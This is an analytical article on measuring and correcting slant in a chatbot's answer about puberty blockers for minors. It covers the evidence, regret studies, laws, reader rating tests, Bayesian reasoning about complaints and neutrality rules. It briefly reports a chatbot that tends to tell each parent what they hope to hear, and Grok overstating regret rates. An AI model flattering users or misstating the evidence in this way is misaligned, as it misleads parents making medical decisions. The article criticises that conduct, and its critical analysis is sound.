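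- In Australia, Queensland and the Northern Territory restrict them. Queensland's ban on new treatment runs until 2030, and the federal government has commissioned a national review.
- In the United States, 26 states had bans by late 2024, as The Public's Radio's *new research finds trans teens have high satisfaction with gender care* noted. A new federal rule ends payments for minors' treatment through Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and 21 state attorneys general are suing to overturn it.
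- New Zealand's ban on new prescriptions lasted less than a year before the High Court set it aside on 21 October 2026.

Both camps overstate what the court rulings establish about medicine. *New Zealand's High Court rules puberty blocker ban for trans youth is unlawful* (Sugg, 2026) reports that the court found the government had consulted too little and had discriminated on the ground of disability. The court did not find that blockers work, and the London judge who let the trial proceed did not find that they are safe.

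The final sentence, "A specialist can discuss the options", is harmless, but what the specialist can offer depends on where the family lives. In Britain a specialist can discuss blockers but cannot prescribe them to a new patient outside the trial. A supporter of access may point to the long wait for an appointment, and a supporter of restriction may suspect that a gender clinic will recommend what it offers. Whom to trust is partly a matter of judgement. The answer could at least mention psychological support, although the evidence for that is no better. The York team found ten studies and rated nine of them low quality.

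With these changes, the test answer might read:

> Puberty blockers stop puberty from going further but do not undo changes that have already happened. Most major American medical associations support them for some adolescents with gender dysphoria, while health authorities in England, Sweden and Finland are more cautious. Systematic reviews rate the evidence on mental health as low or very low certainty, so the drugs may help, make little difference or do harm. Bone density increases more slowly during treatment and may not fully recover. Most adolescents who start blockers go on to hormones, and this sequence can cause infertility if it begins in early puberty. The law depends on where you live. A specialist can explain what is available, including psychological support.

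This is nearly twice the length of the original.

### Hormones, surgery and adults

The evidence differs for blockers, hormones and surgery, so an answer about blockers should not use figures for the other two. The York team could draw no conclusion about blockers' effect on mental health, but found moderate-quality evidence that hormones may improve some aspects of it in the short term. A study of 315 adolescents who started hormones at four American clinics, summarised in NEJM, reported better mental health, appearance congruence (how well the body matches the person's gender) and life satisfaction, but it had no untreated group.

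Surgery is the least reversible of the treatments and has the least support for minors, even among people who favour access to blockers and hormones. Gender Clinic News' *An illusion that demands sacrifice* reports that Colorado, where Democrats comfortably won the 2026 election for governor, voted 52% to 48% to ban transition surgery for minors.

At least one randomised trial has studied adults. Nolan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 64 Australian adults seeking testosterone either to start it at once or to wait three months. At the end of the trial, those who started at once had less gender dysphoria and depression than those who waited. The trial was small and short, and participants knew which group they were in, so it cannot replace a trial of 13-year-olds on a different drug.

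The law also treats adults differently. Bans on treating minors mostly leave adults free to choose, though some American policies treat 18-year-olds as minors. Prisoners are another exception. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Recent Developments in Gender Medicine*, the US Bureau of Prisons called the evidence for hormones in adults weak and planned to taper inmates off them, but a federal judge blocked the policy. Someone who cites that dispute against puberty blockers for teenagers is citing a case about a different drug and different patients.

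### True sentences that leave opposite impressions

Correcting every sentence still leaves a choice of which true sentences to include. That choice can tilt an answer a long way.

On the reversibility of puberty blockers, a supporter of access might write, "Puberty normally resumes when a child stops taking blockers," while a supporter of restriction might write, "In a British study, 43 of 44 children on blockers went on to hormones." Both are true, but a parent who reads only the first will think of blockers as a pause the child can easily end, and one who reads only the second will think they lead automatically to hormones.

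The figure of 43 out of 44 has two possible explanations. The clinic may have been good at choosing children whose dysphoria would last. Or blocking puberty may have made the dysphoria more likely to last, a concern Cass raised because adolescence is when young people ordinarily explore their identity and sexuality. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how many of the 44 would still have wanted hormones if they had gone through puberty first. An honest answer would include both sentences and add that the reason is unknown.

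**Regret.** In November 2026, *JAMA Pediatrics* published a study of former patients who had started hormones at one American clinic, most of them before age 18. *Regret is rare among transgender youth who began hormone therapy* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average score of 4.3 and a median of 0 on a regret scale from 0 to 100. Of the 372 people who completed the scale, 360 said that starting had been the right decision.

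Two newsletters drew opposite lessons from the survey. *Largest "Transition Regret" Study Ever Finds It's Incredibly Rare* (Baum, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours access, put regret at about 3%. Gender Clinic News, which favours restriction, pointed out that 297 of the 698 people invited never replied. Both numbers are correct, but the 3% covers only the patients who replied, and nobody knows how the other 43% feel.

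Those who stayed silent may include people with regrets. Gender Clinic News cites a 2021 survey of 100 people who had detransitioned, of whom only 24 had told their clinics. In *Most trans people who started hormones as teens*, Kinnon MacKinnon, a social scientist not involved in the study, tells Rummler that people with regrets may feel shame and avoid the clinic. Rummler adds that others may have stayed silent for fear of how people would use the data.

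Of 376 respondents who had taken hormones, 13 (3.5%) expressed regret or reported harm at some point. If all 297 people who did not reply had also taken hormones, about 54 of them (18%) would have to report the same for the overall rate to reach 10%. That is roughly five times the rate among those who answered. If half of them did, the overall rate would be 24%. The true rate could therefore be well above 3.5%, but only if the people who did not reply differ sharply from those who did.

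Baum's headline refers to "up to 10 years", and the longest follow-up was nearly 11, but the average was 4.9 years. iDNES.cz's *Chtěli jiné pohlaví skrz hormonální terapii. Litují zpětně svého rozhodnutí?* quotes a psychologist who thinks that is too short, because regret may come later. Regret can also fade, and three of the 13 who had expressed regret or harm no longer did in a later survey. Stopping hormones does not necessarily mean regretting them. Sixty-five respondents, about one in six, had stopped, and nine of those regretted having started.

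None of this evidence is about blockers alone. A 2024 study of 220 young Americans comes closer, since most had taken blockers before hormones. Nine of the 220, or 4%, expressed regret, and Scimex's *Very few young people who access gender-affirming medical care* reports that four of the nine had stopped treatment. But the participants had changed their name, clothes or pronouns in early childhood, with their families' support, so they may differ from a child who first raises the subject at 13. Still, neither study found the "high rates of regret" that Grok claims the evidence shows.

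Truthout cites a study in which suicidality fell by 67% after treatment among hundreds of patients aged 12 to 20. The FTC says in its complaint against WPATH, as quoted in LGB Courage Coalition's *The Weekly News Roundup* (2026), that there is "no competent and reliable scientific evidence" that treatment reduces the risk of suicide. Both can be true, because suicidality covers suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and deaths are far rarer.

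Readers also need the starting rate to interpret a 67% fall, which could be a drop from 30% to 10% or from 3% to 1%. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the drug.

Suicide figures can be presented just as one-sidedly. In 2022 the sociologist Michael Biggs, a critic of medical transition for minors, counted four known or suspected suicides between 2010 and 2020 among about 15,000 patients of England's main youth gender clinic, including those on the waiting list. That is an annual rate of 13 per 100,000 patients (95% confidence interval 4 to 34). A writer could report either that patients died by suicide at more than five times the rate of others their age or that more than 99.9% of patients did not die by suicide. Two of the four were still waiting to be seen, and the numbers are far too small to show whether treatment helped.

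The British trial will not settle whether blockers prevent suicide. At a rate of 13 suicides per 100,000 children a year, 220 children followed for two years would have an expected 0.06 deaths (220 × 2 × 13 ÷ 100,000). An answer can tell parents that suicidal thoughts are more common among these children and need prompt help whatever the family decides about blockers. It should not tell them that blockers prevent suicide, or that researchers have shown they don't.

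### Where the evidence runs out

Checking the facts can settle some of the dispute over the test answer. Puberty blockers do not reverse completed pubertal changes, they slow the gain in bone density, and no completed randomised trial has tested them in adolescents with gender dysphoria. The laws and the reviewers' grades of the evidence are also on record. A developer can check a complaint on any of these points and correct the text if needed, regardless of which side complained.

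Experts disagree on other points: whether a string of weak but mildly favourable studies makes a benefit likely, how fully bones recover, and why so many patients go on to hormones. *Psychological and Physical Health Outcomes Associated with Gender-Affirming Medical Care*, a 2025 review, lists risks to bone and fertility similar to those in the HHS review, and concludes that they call for monitoring and counselling, not necessarily prohibition. An answer should report such disagreements and make clear who holds each view.

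Part of that last disagreement is about risk, and better data might not end it. Doing nothing is not neutral here, since an unwanted puberty also leaves permanent changes. Let *p* be the chance that blockers would leave a particular child better off, *B* the value of the benefit if they do, and *H* the size of the harm if they don't. Treatment is the better bet when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when

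*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Someone who thinks wrongly treating a child is as bad as wrongly refusing treatment would treat if the chance that treatment is the right choice were above 50%. If they thought wrongly treating was four times as bad, they would want a chance above 80%. Two parents could therefore read the same review, agree that the chance is 60%, and choose differently without either being wrong about the medicine.

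Consent raises a similar difficulty. The clinic in the regret study required the young person's agreement and the consent of every parent or guardian with the right to decide. Coutinho says of the British trial, "No child can consent to this." Researchers can test how well 13-year-olds understand a risk to their fertility, but how much understanding is enough, and whether parents may decide when it falls short, are ethical and legal questions.

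People also disagree about what the treatment is for. HHS calls it "sex-rejecting procedures", on the view that a child's sex is fixed and the distress is what needs treatment. Many supporters of access think that the child's gender identity is real and that treatment can bring the body closer to it. Even a study that followed the children for thirty years and measured how many still identified the same way would not settle whether the treatment had corrected something or damaged it.

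## Testing whether the bias lies in the answer or the reader

Correcting the facts won't end the argument about slant, because readers can still object to which true statements an answer includes and how it words them. A developer can study this disagreement by asking people on both sides to rate the same answer for slant. The developer can't tell from each side's average rating whether the answer is slanted or readers are misreading it. The test is more useful if other participants rate versions that the developer has deliberately slanted, because the developer then knows what changed and can check whether the ratings shift accordingly.

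### Setting up a rating test

Everyone has to judge the same words, so the developer should save the answer as plain text, show it beneath the parent's question, and not let participants continue the conversation. The question should be one that people really ask. In the Westwood study of political slant, participants said what else they would ask a chatbot, and the researchers added some of those prompts, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A developer could take a question about puberty blockers from parents' messages, with their permission and without identifying details.

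The next step is to hide the source. *Do You Think It's Biased?* (Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues, 2021) describes the "blind" surveys run by AllSides, a website that rates the political lean of news outlets, in which readers don't learn where an article came from. Hiding the source matters because a reputation is easy to change, as the warnings about ChatGPT in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* showed. To measure the effect of the chatbot's name, a developer can show the name to a random half of the participants.

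Researchers should recruit participants by their position on the issue, since party affiliation only roughly matches it. They could ask whether doctors should be able to prescribe puberty blockers to under-18s with gender dysphoria, and offer four responses: "yes, after assessment", "only in research", "no" and "no firm view". People who choose "only in research" or "no" count as supporters of restriction. The question is best asked a week or two before the test, so that participants don't have their own response fresh in mind when they read the chatbot's answer.

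The developer should set a quota for each group, because online volunteers may lean one way. Spinde and colleagues' 663 American participants averaged −2.9 on a scale from −10 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). AllSides adjusts its survey results to match the American public, which suits a rating meant for everyone. But in a test of the hostile media effect, a single adjusted average would hide the disagreement the developer is trying to measure.

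Strength of feeling needs its own question, such as how much the issue matters to the participant on a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who has campaigned against blockers for years and someone who has barely thought about them may both answer "no". If the most committed members of the two camps disagree sharply but the rest nearly agree, the letters the developer receives probably make the dispute look larger than it is. If uncommitted readers, a third group, also notice a deliberate tilt, ordinary readers probably would too.

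The tilted versions should contain only true statements, because a false one would test whether people can spot errors rather than bias. The developer could tilt the test answer towards access by describing the distress of an unwanted puberty and leaving out the restrictions abroad. To tilt it towards restriction, the developer could begin with the weakness of the evidence and add that most adolescents who start blockers go on to hormones. Someone from each camp should confirm beforehand which side each version favours.

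Each participant reads only one version, chosen at random, because someone who saw two would rate the contrast between them. With three versions, three groups and 200 people for each combination, the test needs 1,800 participants. Some will not read even a short text. Spinde and colleagues excluded 55 people who indicated that they had not read the article they were given. Afterwards, everyone who saw a tilted version should receive the full, corrected answer, since some may have children.

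Language models would be cheaper than 1,800 people but are a poor substitute. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning and correctly identified only 19.2% of "Far Left" content and 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

### What to ask

Small changes in a question about bias can change the result. Spinde and colleagues collected 824 questions and other survey items from 74 studies, narrowed them to 48, and put all 48 to participants who had each read one of 190 news articles. For every question, they calculated an intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between articles. The rest comes from differences between readers and from chance. A score of 100% would mean that everyone who read the same article gave it the same rating.

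These are some of the scores, where X stands for a person or subject in the article:

| Question or statement | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|
| The author strongly opposes/supports X | 48% |
| Strongly biased against/towards X | 33% |
| This article is biased | 22% |
| How biased is the article? | 20% |
| Biased/unbiased | 11% |
| How much would the article influence another person's view? | 2% |

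Readers agreed with each other more when the question named a target, probably because they were then judging the same thing. Someone asked only whether the test answer is "biased" might think of politics, trans people in general or the drug industry. However, the target varied from article to article, which may explain part of the higher agreement. Readers can also agree that an author supports something without agreeing that the article is unfair.

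A developer looking for the hostile media effect needs to record differences between readers, so the question with the highest agreement isn't necessarily the best one for this test. Spinde and colleagues wanted to measure a property of articles, so those differences were a nuisance to them. A question about bias for or against a named target is a reasonable compromise, since it is specific but still lets people disagree about fairness.

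The developer also has to ask which way the answer leans. Suppose supporters of access all rate an answer −1.2 and supporters of restriction all rate it +1.4, on a scale where 0 is neutral. If the developer had asked only how biased the answer was, the ratings would be 1.2 and 1.4, and the two groups would seem to agree even though they see bias in opposite directions.

People answer differently when a question uses the word "biased". On a scale from −10 to 10, the articles in Spinde and colleagues' study averaged 1.5 for favouring a side but −0.6 for how biased they were. People seem readier to say that a text takes a side than to call it biased, perhaps because "biased" is an accusation. The wording used for neutrality matters too. Some of the studies Spinde and colleagues collected asked whether coverage was "strictly neutral", whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's middle option was "relatively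 neutral". A reader who noticed a slight lean might reject the first description and accept the second. A developer who changes the wording between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of the new question for an improvement in the chatbot.

Questions about accuracy should be separate from questions about bias. Spinde and colleagues found that articles readers rated as more biased also tended to be rated as less factual, with a correlation of −0.72. Some readers may have called an article inaccurate because it annoyed them. If participants are asked to mark any sentence they believe is false and say why, the developer can check those specific claims.

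The last row of the table suggests that predictions about other people are the least useful, because readers of the same article hardly agreed on how it would influence someone else. Complaints often depend on such predictions, including the one about how a "frightened parent" would read "low certainty". A developer can test this prediction by asking parents who have read the answer what they think the phrase means.

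The main question about the test answer might be "Does this answer favour one side on whether minors should have access to puberty blockers?" The options run from −3 (strongly against access) through 0 (neither side) to +3 (strongly for access). Raters should also have a "don't know" option, which the developer counts separately from 0.

### What the scores can separate

These invented results come from a test of the original answer and two tilted versions. The midpoint is halfway between the two camps' averages.

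| Version | Supporters of access | Uncommitted readers | Supporters of restriction | Gap between camps | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.2 | +0.2 | +1.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Tilted towards access | −0.2 | +1.2 | +2.3 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| Tilted towards restriction | −2.1 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 2.6 | −0.8 |

When the developer tilts the original text towards access, the two camps' ratings rise by 1.0 and 0.9, and the midpoint moves from 0.1 to 1.05. This shift reflects the change in the text. The gap between the camps barely changes, from 2.6 to 2.5, so it reflects differences between the readers.

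In the notation used earlier, the two camps' ratings are *s* − *a* and *s* + *b*. The gap between them is *a* + *b*, the sum of the two misreadings, whatever the true slant *s*. If the tilt adds *t* to the slant and the misreadings stay the same, the midpoint of the ratings rises by *t*. The test therefore measures *t*, which is about one point here.

Tilting the text does not measure the original answer's slant, *s*. The original's ratings still fit either a nearly neutral answer or a slanted one, because tilting the text would shift either one by the same amount.

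Chance also affects the scores. If ratings within each camp have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 200 people from each camp read each version, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.2 for a change in the midpoint and ±0.4 for a change in the gap. The 0.95 shift in the midpoint is far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.1 change in the gap could easily be.

A gap of 2.6 points is about 1.7 standard deviations, well above the average of 0.67 that Krismer found for news. The readers may just feel strongly, but the two camps could also be understanding a phrase in the answer differently. The developer could test a version that explains "low certainty" in plain words. If the gap fell to 1.8, part of the dispute was about the term, and the developer could fix that part.

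The scale's upper limit can also hide a disagreement. With an average rating of +2.3, many supporters of restriction have already chosen +3 and can't go higher. An answer tilted further towards access would raise only the other camp's ratings, and the gap between the camps would seem to close.

If a tilt that uncommitted readers noticed had not changed either camp's ratings, the developer would have reason to suspect that both camps were rating the subject and hardly looking at the text. Their complaints would then be weak evidence about any particular sentence.

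A text can have a midpoint near zero and still be inaccurate. The original scores 0.1 in this example, but it uses "low certainty" for evidence that several reviews rate as very low certainty. An average over many answers gives a developer even less information about any one of them. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Americans' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Those averages covered 30 political questions, so they could include answers that leaned in opposite directions.

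The midpoint also differs from the average across all participants. If 60% of participants supported restriction and 40% supported access, the original's overall average would be 0.36 (0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 1.2). In a country where restriction was more popular, the same words would seem, on average, to lean further towards access.

### The argument from criticism on both sides

Few organisations run such a test when they face complaints. People often treat criticism from both sides as proof of fairness instead. Soon after buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk wrote, "Being attacked by both right and left simultaneously is a good sign." RNZ's *Annoying both sides doesn't equal getting it right* (2022) collects similar remarks from New Zealand. An editor at the Weekend Herald told subscribers that equal criticism from left and right felt "about right". TVNZ, a state-owned broadcaster, defended its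 political editor by saying that complaints from both sides suggested balance.

Bernal, in *Impartiality and the BBC*, calls it a logical fallacy to conclude that coverage is fair because both sides complain about it. Fair coverage of a bitter dispute may well draw complaints from both sides, but when both complain, one may be right and the other wrong. Bernal adds that the side a bias favours may complain to keep the bias in place and cancel out its opponents' criticism. RNZ mentions another possibility, that the work is bad enough for both sides to notice.

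Tofel argues in *Some Modest Concerns of a Loyal New York Times Reader* that committed partisans will complain whatever a newspaper publishes. He also objects that using the range of criticism as a guide lets the loudest readers define the limits of a story, even though one side may eventually prove entirely right.

In Poynter's *Playing it down the middle*, the media writer Tom Jones withdraws his earlier claim that any time criticism comes from both sides, there is a decent chance the job was done well. He now defends it only for one television interview, in which some viewers thought the presenter had been too hard on a student and others thought she had been too soft. He thinks those criticisms could be evidence of fairness because they were specific and directly opposed.

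Jones's version is better because an interview can't be both too hard and too soft overall, but one of the criticisms may still be right. For example, the two invented complaints about the test answer's sentence on systematic reviews were specific and directly opposed, yet that sentence did overstate how certain the evidence was.

People also use one side's criticism to dismiss the other's. PinkNews' *Right-wingers are accusing the BBC of being ‘pro-trans’* (2025) argues that earlier backlash against the BBC's coverage shows the accusation is false. Some of that backlash concerned an article on puberty blockers that quoted a member of a parents' group. A nonprofit said the BBC had not mentioned that the group promoted conversion therapy. That complaint should be checked separately, but even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the BBC has never favoured the other side.

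### How much the complaints should change a developer's mind

Bayes' rule can show how strong the evidence from complaints is. Suppose, with invented figures, that answers on this subject are either fair or slanted, and that complaints arrive as follows:

| Who complains | Fair answers | Slanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps | 80% | 60% |
| Only one camp | 15% | 38% |
| Neither camp | 5% | 2% |

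A developer who starts with even odds, a 50% chance that the answer is fair, should raise that chance after complaints from both camps to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.57

In this example, Musk is therefore right that complaints from both sides are a good sign, but they are a weak one. If only one side complains, the chance that the answer is fair falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.38), or 28%. One-sided criticism is much stronger evidence against fairness than two-sided criticism is for it. The chance of fairness is highest, at 71%, when neither side complains, but that is rare on a subject like this.

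A developer's initial confidence that the answer was fair matters more than the complaints. A developer who was 90% sure should be 92% sure after complaints from both sides. One who had seen this chatbot make many mistakes and was only 20% sure should rise to just 25%.

The result also depends on how often slanted answers anger both camps. If the favoured camp complains as a tactic, as Bernal expects, that figure might be 80% rather than 60%. Complaints from both sides would then be equally common for fair and slanted answers, so they should not change anyone's mind about whether an answer is fair. At 90%, they would lower the chance that it is fair to 47%. If complaints will come regardless, as in Tofel's view, they also cannot help distinguish fair answers from slanted ones.

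In *Full text of A. G. Sulzberger's 2024 Reuters Memorial Lecture*, the publisher of the New York Times similarly says that anger on all sides doesn't show whether a news organisation is right or wrong. He believes that fair and accurate coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is bound to anger everyone, and reports that accusations of bias for and against Israel are almost always equal in volume and intensity. But balanced complaints about the coverage as a whole don't show whether a particular headline is right. Early in the Gaza war, the Times trusted Hamas's claim that Israel had caused a deadly explosion at a hospital too much in a headline, which it changed within hours and later explained as an error.

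### What a large audience does to complaints

The table of probabilities leaves out the size of the audience. Suppose that 100,000 people in each camp read an answer and that one in every 10,000 complains. The developer can expect ten complaints from each camp, and the chance of at least one from a given camp is

1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.99995

Even if 99.99% of readers never write, an answer with enough readers will almost certainly draw complaints from both sides. If the same answer had only 1,000 readers in each camp, the chance of a complaint from a given camp would be about 10%, and the chance of complaints from both would be about 1%.

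Suppose the answer is badly slanted towards access, and one in 1,000 supporters of restriction complains but only one in 100,000 supporters of access does. With 100,000 readers in each camp, the developer can expect about 100 complaints from supporters of restriction and one from supporters of access. There is still a 63% chance that at least one supporter of access complains, which would let the developer say that both sides had complained. With a million readers in each camp, at least one such complaint would be almost certain.

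Each camp's complaint rate is more informative than the fact that both sides complained, but to calculate it a developer needs to know how many people in that camp saw the answer. The BBC had complaint counts without the equivalent audience figures. In March 2024 its director of editorial policy, David Jordan, told MPs that just under 4,000 people had complained that its Gaza coverage was biased against Israel and more than 4,000 that it was biased in Israel's favour. *8,000 complaints made about BBC's Gaza coverage since Israel-Hamas war began* (Tobitt, 2024) reports that he said the similar totals reflected the differing opinions in the country.

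Jordan may be right about why the totals were similar, but similar totals don't show that the coverage was fair. If one camp had twice as many viewers as the other, equal totals would mean the smaller camp complained at twice the rate. The totals also depend on how well each side organises, since a campaign group can produce a thousand emails in an afternoon.

The number of complaints can also differ from the number of faults. PinkNews reports that the BBC upheld 20 impartiality complaints about a single incident, the presenter Martine Croxall's reaction to the term "pregnant people" in a news broadcast. One complaint that lists three false sentences in a chatbot's answer may give the developer more to correct.

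### Stronger evidence

A verified error is better evidence than any number of complaints, because it doesn't depend on who noticed it. For example, ten viewers complained that the BBC had underreported South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. Jordan told MPs that the BBC's UK output had given the two countries' submissions different amounts of live coverage because of a hearing about another scandal. The news department later thought this had perhaps been a mistake. The ten complaints were specific enough to check, and they pointed to a possible fault that the near-even split among 8,000 could not reveal.

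A single error doesn't prove that the whole answer is slanted, since careless writers make mistakes in both directions. Slant becomes more likely when several errors favour the same side. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of five errors all favouring the same side would be 1 in 16.

Objections are also stronger evidence than most complaints when they come from readers whose side the error favours. A supporter of access who says that an answer exaggerates how well bones recover has little reason to invent the problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that such readers object to 10% of answers that contain the error and 1% of those that don't. A developer who initially saw a 50% chance of the error should raise that to about 91% after an objection (0.10 ÷ 0.11). Chang's reviewers raised an objection of this kind, about bone density.

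Such objections are rare, so a developer may have to ask for them. The rating test can include the question, "Does any sentence make your own side's case look stronger than it is?" Many people will say no, but the sentences that others name are a good place to start looking for bias. Someone still has to check whether each objection is right, and a few participants may be pretending to belong to the side they oppose.

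A change in ratings after a correction can show whether an error was part of what readers were reacting to. Suppose the developer changes "low certainty" to "low or very low certainty", adds a plain explanation, and leaves everything else alone. New participants then give these average ratings:

| Version | Supporters of access | Supporters of restriction | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.2 | +1.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
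| Corrected | −1.3 | +0.9 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Supporters of restriction now see half a point less slant, so part of their objection was evidently to the text. Fixing it hardly changed the ratings from supporters of access. The developer would need about 400 people from each camp for each version to be confident that the gap had narrowed, because that sample gives a margin of error of about ±0.3.

The participants must not know that they are reading a correction. People who complained about the original may rate the new version more kindly because the developer listened to them, and their opponents may distrust it for the same reason. The correction must also be the only change. If the developer had corrected the sentence and moved it to the top, nobody could tell which change had affected the ratings.

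In this example, the correction moves the midpoint from 0.1 to −0.2, slightly further from zero, so a developer who treated zero as the target would be tempted to restore the mistake. The correction should stay even if both camps dislike it, because a parent needs to know how weak the evidence is. If the ratings hadn't changed, the original sentence would still have been wrong, and the developer would have learned that readers were objecting to something else.

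## Neutrality standards that judge the text

If an average rating of zero is the wrong target, a developer needs another way to decide what counts as a fair answer. One approach is to judge the text by a rule rather than by either camp's reaction. Five such rules come up often, and they would change the test answer in different ways.

### Five rules for one answer

| Rule | Change to the test answer | Objection from supporters of access | Objection from supporters of restriction |
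|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | "I can't discuss this. Please ask a doctor." | The parent may not learn that a treatment exists while puberty continues. | The parent may arrive at a clinic without knowing how weak the evidence is. |
| Give each side equal space | Add 18 words in favour of blockers | Foreign bans are politics and shouldn't count as part of a medical debate. | Nobody should pad the weaker case to reach a word count. |
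| Treat mirrored questions the same | Give the same facts to parents who ask why blockers are safe and why they are dangerous | A hostile question shouldn't get as much help as a sincere one. | The same slanted answer, given twice, is still slanted. |
| Weight claims by the evidence | Write "low or very low certainty" and put the effect on bones first | Bone loss is easier to measure than relief from distress, so it will always come first. | An unproven benefit doesn't belong in the answer at all. |
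| Defer to medical bodies | Open with one body's position | Reasonable if the body is the AAP, but not if it is the US health department. | Reasonable if the body is the US health department, but not if it is the AAP. |

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) rate refusing to answer as fair, safe and clear, but not useful. They warn that a refusal could also keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A softer version, which they call avoidance, gives related information without answering the question. The test answer would do this if it kept only its first and last sentences. Both sentences are true, but the parent would read about the drugs' long use for early puberty and nothing about their risks, so an evasive answer can still favor one side.

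Equal space is the easiest rule to check. The test answer spends 13 words on the medical associations' support and 31 on doubts and restrictions. This sentence would even the score:

> Many young people with gender dysphoria find puberty distressing, and blockers can prevent some of its permanent changes.

A parent might well want to know that. But a developer who followed the rule would have needed 18 words even if they added nothing useful. Someone also has to decide which side each sentence supports. If the sentence about restrictions in other countries counts as background rather than argument, the totals become 13 and 23.

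When parents ask mirrored questions, treating them the same can mean giving each an equally strong case for the side they asked about, or giving everyone the same factual claims. A chatbot can meet the first standard by telling each parent what they hope to hear. Stanford's private chatbot came close to doing this when Chang and colleagues asked it about the dangers and the safety of blockers. A chatbot that gives every parent the same inaccurate paragraph meets the second standard. Neither standard would have caught the test answer's overstatement of the evidence.

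The evidence rule would have caught it, and that is a strong point in its favour. Its weakness is that the certainty of a finding doesn't determine how much the finding matters. A scan can measure bone density precisely, but researchers have to rely on questionnaires to measure distress, so strict weighting favours whatever is easiest to measure. The rule also provides no way to compare the importance of a slower gain in bone density with that of an unwanted beard or breasts.

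A developer who defers to medical bodies doesn't have to judge the evidence, but still has to choose which bodies to defer to. A chatbot that followed the leading bodies in each parent's country would give British and German families different accounts of the same drug. It can avoid most of this problem by naming the body and the date, because "The AAP supports access to blockers" is true whether or not the AAP is right.

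### False balance

Equal space can produce false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. For example, "Experts disagree about whether blockers undo earlier changes" wrongly favours the case for access, because the drugs do not undo those changes. "Experts disagree about whether blockers make every patient infertile" wrongly favours the case for restriction, because the drugs do not have that effect on every patient.

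To accuse an answer of false balance, a critic has to know which claim the evidence favours, and people dispute that on gender medicine. DeVito considers the science settled, while some supporters of restriction are just as sure that the systematic reviews have settled it the other way. A developer who accepted either view would remove the other side's case from the answer. If the question is still open, that omission can mislead a parent as badly as false balance can when the question is settled.

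It helps to ask what exactly is supposed to be settled:

- Do blockers undo changes that have already happened? They don't, and an answer need not make room for anyone who thinks otherwise.
- Do blockers improve mental health? The reviewers' grades leave both "yes" and "no" open.
- Should a 13-year-old be able to take them? Values come into this, so evidence alone can't settle it.

Grading evidence and recommending treatment are separate steps, and the Endocrine Society did both in its guideline. The second reply therefore doesn't have to be read as taking the reviewers' side against the medical associations, though a supporter of access might object that it does. The test answer puts the associations and the reviews in consecutive sentences, and a parent could easily take them for opponents. A better version might say, "Even some groups that support the treatment acknowledge that the evidence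 for it is weak." Supporters of restriction may think this is too easy on the associations, and supporters of access may dislike "even", which could be cut without changing the point.

### The words for the treatment and the patient

A developer can get the facts and their weight right and still choose words that one camp rejects. These four terms cause much of the trouble:

| Term | What its critics object to | Plainer description |
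|---|---|---|
| Gender-affirming care | It assumes that doctors should affirm the identity, and that the treatment is good for the patient. | Puberty blockers, hormones or surgery |
| Sex-rejecting procedures (the US health department's term) | It assumes that the patient is rejecting their true nature, and ignores the distress. | Puberty blockers, hormones or surgery |
| Sex assigned at birth | It suggests that somebody chose the sex instead of observing it. | Sex recorded at birth |
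| Biological sex | It can imply that the body settles who someone is. | The organ or hormone that matters to the question |

The test answer contains none of these terms, so a short answer about one drug can avoid them. It does contain "gender dysphoria", which anyone who denies that the condition is real will object to. The developer can reasonably keep the term because it names the diagnosis for which doctors prescribe the drug, and a parent will need it at the clinic.

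A chatbot could also attribute both terms, as in "treatment that the AAP calls gender-affirming care and the US health department calls sex-rejecting procedures". This is accurate, and useful to a parent who has seen both phrases but doesn't realise they cover the same treatments. But it adds 15 words before the answer has explained anything. A supporter of access could also complain that it gives a government's recent coinage the same standing as a common medical term. Attributing only one term would be worse, since the other would then look like the chatbot's own.

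Plain description works well for drugs but less well for people. If a parent writes "my son" about a child who identifies as a girl, repeating "son" pleases one camp and changing it to "daughter" pleases the other. "Your child" avoids the choice in a short answer, but gendered pronouns are hard to avoid in a long conversation. Some plain descriptions can also sound like judgments. "Removing healthy breasts" literally describes one operation, but supporters of access would hear "healthy" as an accusation. "Chest surgery" is so vague that a parent might not know what it involves. "Surgery to remove the breasts" is clear and leaves out the adjective. A developer can test other disputed words by asking whether a parent would lose any information without them.

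### How OpenAI and Anthropic score neutrality

Both companies have turned parts of these rules into automated tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, including gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative question. The test looks for five faults:

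- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- expressing a political opinion as the chatbot's own;
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI uses its own model, GPT-5 thinking, to score each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to check the grader, and even those don't score zero. The company reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Emotionally charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

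The test answer would probably do well. It doesn't dismiss the parent, offer an opinion or refuse, so a grader could mark it down for slant only under the fourth category. To do that, the grader has to decide which views are legitimate, which is also what the dispute over false balance is about. The grader might miss the error about the certainty of the evidence, because factual accuracy isn't one of the five categories.

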